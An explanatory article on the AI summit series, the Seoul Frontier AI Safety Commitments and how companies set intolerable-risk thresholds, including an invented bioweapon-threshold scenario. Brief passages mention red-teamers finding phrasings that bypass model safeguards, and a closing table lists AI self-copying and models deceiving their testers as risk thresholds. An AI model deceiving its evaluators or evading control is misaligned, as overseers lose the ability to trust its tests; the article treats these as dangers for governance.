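# AI Summit Pledges by Companies and Thresholds for Intolerable Risk

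## The AI summits and the Seoul pledge in outline

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to manage advanced artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first in November 2023. At the second, which opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to set out the point at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that point. Four more companies joined in February 2025.

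The pledge covers only frontier AI. The official text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines this as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This excludes narrow systems such as chess programs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, finds that the severe risks companies most often plan for are models that help someone build a biological weapon, models that automate cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research.

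### The summit series

| Summit | Place | Host | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | France | from 10 February 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | India | February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) |

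The first summit concentrated on the dangers of AI. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) include a roundtable on the risks to global safety from the misuse of frontier AI. All 28 governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding promise to cooperate more closely on AI risks, and several companies agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the Seoul pledge, cites a Politico story from late April 2024 that three of four major developers that had agreed to the testing had yet to give the institute access. There were therefore already doubts about one set of voluntary promises when the next summit opened.

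In Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day, and the companies' pledge came out the same day. Ministers met on the second day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a statement with a parallel promise to identify their own risk thresholds.

The companies had promised to publish their policies by the Paris summit. New Delhi hosted the next summit a year later, and India has since handed the series to Switzerland, as ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti announced the Geneva dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In the same speech he warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, which are rather different risks from the weapons and cyberattacks in the companies'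 policies. The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives its two priorities as AI that drives innovation and social progress, and AI that people develop and use reliably and responsibly.

### The twenty signatories

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
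| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

Most of these companies are American, but the British government emphasized the others. Its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ahead of the rest of the list. Eight of the 16 had made the earlier promise on access at Bletchley Park, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes that first group as Western-centric. A safety promise that binds only Western developers is weaker because a competitor elsewhere may release a dangerous model even if they hold theirs back. The law firm Freshfields saw particular significance in having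 Chinese and American companies on one list, noting in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the two countries have the strongest AI industries and regulate technology in different ways.

Companies are to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Zhipu would consult the Chinese government, and OpenAI the US government. Twenty companies in six countries could therefore all keep the pledge and still set different thresholds, with no common body to judge them.

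The four later signatories joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, and raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three (MLex, 2025). Nvidia was an odd addition because it mainly designs the chips on which other companies train their models. Its share price had just plummeted after DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is not a signatory, released a cheap and capable model.

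### Company safety frameworks before and after Seoul

Some companies had already published safety frameworks, the kind of document that the signatories promised to publish. A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic credited its work when it published the first example, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic based the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more catastrophic harm a model could do, the stricter the safety and security measures it needs. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to meet those standards, it would have to pause training temporarily. The British government adopted the approach, calling it "responsible capability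 scaling", and asked leading developers to publish their policies. Six did so on 27 October 2023, days before Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's accompanying paper recommended that developers state in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework.

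The Seoul pledge committed more companies to publishing a framework focused on severe risks and set the French summit as the deadline. All 16 companies made this promise, including some that had never written a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had little new work to do, while others had to start almost from nothing. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said at the time that the pledge would promote wider use of practices like her company's own framework. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Companies can also revise their frameworks easily. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's index of company policies.

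### Thresholds, safeguards and red lines

The pledge centers on the intolerable-risk threshold, the point at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable unless the company adequately reduces it. Companies can express this threshold in more than one way.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. One of Anthropic's, which METR reproduces, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, create or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can test for it by giving novices access to the model, setting them relevant tasks, and measuring how much further they get than they would without it.

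A risk threshold is stated in terms of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, nuclear operators must show that the probability of a serious failure is extraordinarily low before they may run a plant, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. A hypothetical threshold for an AI model might be "less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a thousand deaths". Such a threshold is much closer to what people worry about than a score on a biology test, but it is much harder to check, because the risk depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed.

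Once a company knows that a model is dangerous, it can use mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. Examples include training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon and guarding its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, a model might refuse nearly every request for help with a pathogen, but a determined user could still find a phrasing that gets past the refusals and go on to cause harm. The Seoul signatories promised to keep this residual risk, not the model's raw ability, below their thresholds. Companies therefore have a reason to start on safeguards early. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the real one as a warning. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Gemini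 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the real one, and the company responded by testing more often and bringing its mitigations forward.

A red line is stricter. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments that campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its first example is a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. Supporters of that ban would keep it even if the system had passed a safety review. Some advocates want to forbid capabilities as well as uses. In the programme of its event on extreme risks, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, describes the campaign as seeking "categorical prohibitions" on both what people may build an AI system to do and what they may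 use it for.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually responds first by adding safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for release, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* permitted this response, since it requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development but allows the company to continue building it. A red line against the same capability would have ruled out Astra regardless of its safeguards.

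Red lines and thresholds overlap, and people in the field often use the terms interchangeably. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* groups red lines with capability thresholds as related concepts. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the Seoul pledge as an agreement to set out "red lines", but she meant points at which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which makes them thresholds in the sense used above. Even the *Global Call* has a conditional example, a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, which presumably allows a controlled release. The Seoul commitments also include a prohibition, which applies when no mitigation is good enough. So the disagreement is less about whether there should be limits than about whether safeguards can ever justify crossing one, and who judges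 the safeguards. Under the pledge, the company judges whether the residual risk is low enough.

Supporters of the pledge did not present it as sufficient on its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called the pledge a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

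The *Global Call* goes much further, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and to build on and enforce companies' existing voluntary commitments. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, so the demand for binding limits comes partly from inside the companies that made the Seoul pledge. Can a promise that companies make to governments secure the limits that red-line advocates want?

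## What the Seoul text requires of a company

The Seoul commitments are roughly 900 words long and consist of opening provisions, eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, and a few notes that define terms. The UK government records no change to the wording since Seoul, so the four later signatories accepted the same text as the first sixteen.

| Paragraph | What the company promises |
|---|---|
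| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether a model has breached them, and monitor how close it is |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to halt if mitigations cannot keep the risks below it |
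| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| VI | To follow paragraphs I to V, with internal rules, assigned roles and enough resources |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out the pledge, with some exceptions |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks, its framework and its adherence, if they do |

The opening provisions also list existing good practices, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognize AI-generated audio and images. The distinctive promises are in paragraphs II and IV.

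### Which models count

Every promise applies only to frontier models, so a company first has to decide whether a model is one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that an earlier British definition compared models with "today's most advanced models", while the Seoul definition leaves out "today's". The frontier therefore moves as models improve. A model that can help someone build a weapon may fall outside the pledge a year later because better models have been released, even though it is still just as capable of helping.

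A new model can also fall outside the Seoul text's scope. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The Seoul text does not define "deploy". Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model's first safety report until 16 April, according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI. Between those dates, a Google manager said the company considered the release "experimental". The text also leaves unclear whether a model counts as deployed when only the company's own staff use it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective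 Altruism Forum, calls it regrettable that the text contains nothing on internal deployment, since much of the danger may come from companies using their models to develop further AI.

### Paragraph II: setting the thresholds

Under paragraph II, each company will set out the thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless it is "adequately mitigated". The sentence does not specify who decides what is intolerable. In its summary for clients, Freshfields wrote that the company does. This is hard to avoid because, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out, there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, so each developer determines its own.

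Companies also have to decide what "severe" means. Alaga and his colleagues call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though they admit that the figures are somewhat arbitrary. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley use a much broader definition of intolerable risk, which includes severe harm to human rights, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". A company could satisfy paragraph II with either definition, but the broader one would require a threshold for mass discrimination as well as plans for engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids.

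A company also does not have to express its thresholds in any particular form. A note to the text says it can use capabilities, estimates of risk (see the next section), safeguards, where the model will be used, or other factors. For example, it could decide that a model with a certain level of hacking skill poses an intolerable risk only if a criminal gang could break into the servers that store its weights.

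After a company sets its thresholds, it must check whether a model has breached them and monitor how close the model is to doing so. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are one way to do this monitoring.

The text uses "will" for the company's actions up to this point and "should" for the rest of the paragraph. In technical standards, "should" normally marks a recommendation, which may be why people often overlook this part.

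Companies should seek input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but they do not need approval from them. A company could consult its government, reject the advice and still keep this part of the pledge. The company also chooses which other actors to trust.

The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. The text names none, but the Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate, and all six home countries belong to it. However, the convention is an awkward model for a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as cases where governments chose prohibition over managed mitigation. Paragraph II, by contrast, relies on mitigation. A company can align with the convention by refusing to help anyone make a weapon, but the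 convention doesn't specify how much accidental help from a chatbot is too much.

Finally, companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The explanation lets outside readers see whether a company reasoned from the harm it expects or copied a competitor. The examples clarify words like "significant" and "meaningful", which a company could otherwise interpret to fit any test result.

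A note attached to paragraph II adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This rules out a threshold such as "unacceptable danger to society", because no test could settle whether a model had reached it. The note does not specify who must be able to make the assessment. A precise threshold and confidential results are enough if only the company's own staff must be able to make it, but the company also has to publish the results if anyone outside must be able to.

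### Paragraph IV: what triggers a halt

Paragraph IV requires companies to set out explicit processes that they intend to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. These processes must allow companies to continue developing and deploying the model only if "they assess" that the residual risk would remain below the thresholds. The halt clause, which opens with the words "in the extreme", covers cases where mitigations "cannot" keep the risks that low. In those cases, companies "commit" to stop both development and deployment of the model entirely.

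The pledge limits residual risk, not capability, so a company has to halt development only if no available mitigation can reduce that risk enough. Readers have often taken it to mean that a dangerous capability is enough to stop development. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the companies would stop further development if a model breached the limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the pledge as encouraging companies to identify "redlines for concerning capabilities".

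Two companies might have equally capable models, both of which could help a novice make a pathogen more dangerous. The first plans to offer its model through a website, where the company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and ban them. The second plans to publish the weights, after which anyone can remove the refusals and nobody can monitor how the model is used. A rule based on capability would treat the two companies alike, but under paragraph IV the first might reasonably go ahead while the second would have to change its plans.

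The text does not explain how a company can keep a model's residual risk "below" a threshold that is stated as a capability, as most companies' thresholds are. Safeguards around a model do not make it less capable. A model that can explain how to culture anthrax still has that capability after its developer has trained it to refuse. In practice, the company has to make a second judgment about how much risk it will accept from a model that has already crossed the threshold. That judgment determines whether to halt, but nothing in paragraph II clearly obliges the company to write it down.

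The qualifiers in paragraph IV all leave decisions with the company. "They assess" is the most important, because whether the company may go ahead depends on its own opinion of the residual risk. A company that made an honest mistake would therefore not break the promise, even if the model later contributed to a disaster.

The word "cannot" is nearly as important. A mitigation might be technically possible but cost a billion dollars or delay a release by a year. If the company declines to apply it for that reason, it is not obvious whether the company "cannot" apply it or merely will not. The sensible reading is that the company must either apply the mitigation or halt, because going ahead without it would leave the risk above the threshold.

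The phrase "in the extreme" probably adds less than it seems to, because the condition that follows is complete without it. The UK government's press release rendered it as "in the most extreme circumstances", which suggests that ministers expected halts to be rare. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could still argue that its own case was not extreme.

The two promises in paragraph IV have different implications for a company that cannot tell whether its safeguards are good enough. The promise to proceed only after a favorable assessment implies that the company should wait. The halt clause applies only if mitigations cannot keep the risk down, which a company in doubt has not established. The more cautious promise has the weaker wording, because it describes what a company's processes include, whereas in the halt clause the companies "commit".

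*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, calls the clause a strong pre-commitment which ensures that preventing an emergency takes precedence over commercial pressure to deploy. The wording supports this description, since it contains no exception for cost or competitors' actions. But the people who must decide whether the clause applies work for the company facing that pressure.

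A halt need not be permanent. Bengio interpreted it as lasting only "until they can make them safe". The text supports this reading because a company that later found an adequate mitigation would no longer meet the condition for halting.

### What the company must disclose, and what it may change

Paragraph VII requires public transparency about how the company carries out the first six paragraphs, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, such as a working method for bypassing its safeguards. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do damage disproportionate to its benefit to society, so trade secrecy alone is not a sufficient reason. The company itself makes this judgment, and outsiders can hardly dispute it without seeing what was withheld. The company should still share the withheld details with trusted actors,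 including its home government, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the commitments.

Paragraph VIII allows companies even more leeway. They must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks. A company that involves nobody can comply, but only if it says so. PauseAI alleged that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had violated only the "spirit" of paragraph I, under which companies consider external evaluations "as appropriate", but had "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII by not revealing whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Sixty British lawmakers signed the group's open letter. Nolan reported in late August, five months after the public first got access to the model, that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute.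 If that answer satisfies paragraph VIII, it is because the paragraph sets no deadline for the explanation.

The broadest qualifier appears before the numbered paragraphs. Because the science is still developing, companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided they publish updates with their reasons. Some flexibility is sensible, since a threshold written in 2024 could turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the provision lets companies weaken their approaches as well as strengthen them, and they can act on a change before announcing it. The text refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which, read literally, includes the halt clause and would leave only the outcomes fixed. The first outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which is far vaguer than a promise to stop.

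### An invented example: a model that can help with biological weapons

Suppose a signatory called Northfield is training a large general-purpose model. Its framework has a threshold for substantial help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make a biological weapon. Two-thirds of the way through training, Northfield tests a saved copy by giving volunteers planning tasks that use harmless microbes as stand-ins. Volunteers with access to the model complete far more of the tasks than volunteers with only a search engine.

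Paragraph I did not clearly require Northfield to run this test so early. It requires an assessment before deployment, but requires assessments before and during training only "as appropriate." Northfield decides what is appropriate and whether to bring in independent evaluators or government testers. If it had waited, it might have unknowingly kept a dangerous model on poorly guarded servers for months.

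Under paragraph II, Northfield must now judge whether the result breaches the threshold. That depends largely on how it interprets "substantial". The biologists on its staff might think the volunteers would still have failed in a real laboratory, while the security team might think the result is bad enough to breach the threshold. Outsiders may have commented when Northfield wrote the threshold, but they have no say in applying it to this model.

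Suppose Northfield accepts that its model has crossed the threshold. It can still continue training, because under paragraph IV it follows the process it wrote beforehand, which allows further development if the company assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. An unreleased model is dangerous mainly if someone steals it or an insider misuses it, so Northfield tightens security around the weights, one of the measures that paragraph III mentions, and resumes training. It doesn't need permission, and the text doesn't require it to alert its home government first.

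As the release date approaches, Northfield trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations, and hires red-teamers to attack both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks commonly test capabilities before mitigation, then call for an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. After 40 hours, one red-teamer finds a phrasing that gets past both safeguards. Northfield fixes the flaw, as paragraph V requires it to find additional mitigations when needed, and the red-teamers start again. The text contains no standard for what is good enough, so if the next break takes 200 hours, Northfield must decide for itself, while customers wait, whether to release the model.

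Now suppose the attacks keep succeeding. Northfield can still avoid a halt by offering the model only to laboratories it has vetted, because limiting access is also a mitigation. The halt clause takes effect only if Northfield concludes that limited access would still leave too much risk. Northfield must then stop developing the model as well as withhold it. The text does not specify whether Northfield must delete the weights, or may build a successor with the same methods and data.

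Paragraph VI requires Northfield to assign particular people responsibility for these decisions throughout, and to give them the resources to make the decisions properly. These people could all be employees who report to the chief executive. Under paragraph VII, the company tells the public how it handled the threshold but leaves out the test tasks and the successful attacks, because publishing them would help attackers. It should share those details with its home government as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, it explains which outsiders took part, and it can meet this requirement by saying that none did.

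Northfield could also have taken an easier course when the first results came in. It could have rewritten the threshold to cover only people with no scientific training, found that the model gave them little help, and published its reasons. The opening provisions would have allowed this, although it is hard to see how Northfield would then have been managing the risk "effectively".

### What the text leaves out

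The commitments contain no common threshold. The ministers' parallel statement deferred the matter to later proposals, to be developed with companies, civil society and academics, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The pledge also has no verifier. Six months after Seoul, Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, held a conference near San Francisco for about 100 people from the signatories and research organizations. Its call for submissions, in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, listed questions by numbered commitment. Under paragraph II, the British government, which had brokered the pledge, was still asking "Who should set thresholds and why?" and how anyone could validate them.

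In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a written answer, a junior technology minister welcomed a recent Google framework and mentioned discussions between the institute and developers, but gave no assessment (Clark (2025), in *Google*). Asked the same day what the government was doing to make signatories generally keep their promises, the minister replied that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The answer mentions no penalty, and the commitments provide for none. A company that breaks them risks damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter laws later.

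The commitments set a deadline for publishing a framework but no other time limits, even for a company whose model has crossed a threshold. A company could take a day or a year to decide whether a breach had occurred, and the public might not learn of it until afterwards.

The commitments also contain no rule on withdrawal. A signatory can leave without giving notice or reasons, and no provision keeps the halt clause in force for a model it is already training.

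## How a threshold for intolerable risk can be set

The Seoul text lets a company state its thresholds in almost any form, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. But "intolerable" describes harm to people, and before release a company can mostly test only a model's capabilities. There are three main ways to connect those capabilities to harm.

| Starting point | Evidence | Who usually judges | Main weakness |
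|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | Tests of the model, and trials of people with and without it | The company's testers, sometimes with outside experts | Skill is only a rough guide to harm |
| An estimated risk | Forecasts of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do | Forecasters and specialists in the threat | There are few past cases to check the forecasts against |
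| An outcome to prevent | Attack scenarios, then tests of the skills each would need | The company's threat analysts | A scenario that nobody imagined gets no threshold |

### Starting from capabilities or outcomes

Most companies start from a model's capabilities because they can test for them. They run trials with novices, and they also give the model exam questions or have it attack practice networks. Their staff then judge whether the result amounts to, say, "significant" help.

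A trial can show that a chatbot helps novices plan an attack, but not how many novices want to carry one out, whether they could get the materials, or how well the authorities would respond, all of which help determine the harm. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

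The wording of a capability threshold can also diverge from what the company meant by it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, read literally, covered "many models already". The company still judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. That judgment may well be right, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the text.

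Meta instead starts from outcomes, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). One such outcome is a fully automated takeover of a corporate network protected by best security practice. Meta describes an attack that would achieve this far more cheaply than criminals for hire, or in a short time, and then identifies the skill the attack requires, which is solving difficult hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta still tests a capability, but readers can see why it matters. Jackson and colleagues worry that such dramatic scenarios distract companies from common attacks that AI is gradually making easier.

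Lawmakers often rely on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure but is an even less direct indicator of harm than capability, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

### Risk thresholds in other industries

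Older industries often set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators do this in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

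Between two such lines, many regulators require an operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A similar rule would clarify what "cannot" means in the Seoul halt clause: a company could cite cost as a reason for going without a safeguard only if the risk were below the upper line.

It is less clear where the numbers should come from. Most regulators seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, which may be why so many set the acceptable likelihood of an individual's death at one in a million per year. They agree far less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Companies' AI thresholds mostly concern disasters, so copying would do little to settle which number to use.

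Shipping regulators tried to calculate a risk threshold by using aviation to estimate how much benefit society should get for each death it accepts. They measured benefit by company revenue and applied the resulting ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI because revenue would not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

A threshold also means little unless it specifies which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times each old one, but the total allowance barely changed because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. A threshold that covers only harm within 12 months of a model's release would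 exclude a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

### A worked example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ten groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 1%. The added risk is 10 × (1% − 0.1%), or 0.09 successful attacks a year, which is about one every 11 years. The company has decided to tolerate no more than 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years.

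| Share of the added risk that safeguards stop | Added attacks per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | Fails |
| 99% | 0.0009 | Fails |
| 99.9% | 0.00009 | Passes |

Safeguards that stop 99% of the danger leave nine times as much risk as the company will tolerate, so it needs safeguards that stop 99.9%.

Even then, the model passes by only a tenth. It would fail if there were 12 attempts a year instead of ten, or if it raised the chance of success to 1.2% instead of 1%. No government can count secret plots that accurately, and telling a 1% chance from 1.2% would take a trial with tens of thousands of participants.

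Realistic ranges are much wider. Suppose experts can only narrow the number of attempts to between one and 100 a year, and the model raises the chance of success to somewhere between 0.2% and 5%. The added risk before safeguards could then be anywhere from 0.001 to 4.9 attacks a year. Safeguards would have to stop 90% of these attacks at the low end and 99.998% at the high end.

How well the safeguards work is also uncertain. Testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without success to be 95% confident that the safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 tries. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent.

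The company must also choose a baseline. The example compares the model with a world without AI, but a company might compare it with models that are already available. Ten successive models could then each add 0.00009 to the risk from the one before. Each would pass, but together they would add 0.0009, the level that failed in the table. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines.

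### The objection that the estimates are false precision

A skeptic could say that the example turns guesses into a decimal and then presents it as a finding. Experience with other rare disasters supports this objection. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Even with that wide range, the estimate drew heavy criticism for relying on so many assumptions.

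Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose low estimates, and the calculation makes those estimates look scientific.

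The main reply is that a capability threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, whether or not they write the amount down. Raman and colleagues likewise note that capability tests contain an implicit tolerance for risk. For example, a company that permits its model to give novices "minor" help with pathogens must believe that few novices will try to make a weapon, or that nearly all who try will still fail. If thousands were trying, the same help might be intolerable.

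The reply shows that nobody can avoid making the estimate, but it does not make the estimate any better. A bad number could do more damage than an admission of ignorance if a board treats it as decisive. The best reason to write the numbers down is that other people can then dispute them, which is hard to do with the word "significant". In the example, an intelligence agency could challenge the ten attempts and a biologist could challenge the 1%.

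Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk it would accept. It would then map how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would become too high. It would use this estimate to help set a capability threshold, which would guide most of its decisions.

Measuring risk in deaths or dollars would let a company check whether it is being much stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens. Choosing the tolerance in advance also makes it harder to adjust it to fit a model that is ready. To discourage convenient estimates, the company could have a different assessor judge each step of an attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it.

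Under this proposal, the risk estimate should inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company could leave its threshold unchanged if the capability had large benefits or if the company had good reason to distrust the estimate. A high estimate might trigger a notice to the board or extra tests by outsiders instead of an automatic halt. This is sensible while forecasts are so poor, but it means the company is not bound by the estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to ultimately set risk thresholds, and would rely on the thresholds more if forecasting improved.

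### The Berkeley proposals

Raman and colleagues would deal with uncertainty by setting thresholds low. They want ones that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety for mistakes in testing. Their 2025 paper proposes thresholds in eight domains, several of which most company frameworks leave out.

| Domain | A model crosses the line if it... | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | It could help both novices and experts cause mass casualties |
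| Cyberattacks | can assist in new or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt, or exposes new kinds of target | Attacks could disable infrastructure on an unprecedented scale |
| Autonomy | can do key work toward improving AI models, copy itself, greatly speed up sensitive research, or help develop offensive autonomous weapons | People could lose control of systems in critical settings |
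| Persuasion and manipulation | enables fraud that outpaces current methods, or produces false claims that cause immediate severe harm | Manipulation could undermine democracy and draw people into extremism |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its testers about its abilities or safety | Tests for all the other dangers would become unreliable |
| Toxic content | produces illegal material on request, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Models have already encouraged self-harm, and people have used them to make sexual abuse imagery |
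| Discrimination | exceeds accepted industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal results | Whole groups could lose access to credit or good health care |
| Economic disruption | can displace many workers without adequate support, leaving large populations unable to subsist | Sudden unemployment could deepen inequality and destabilize societies |

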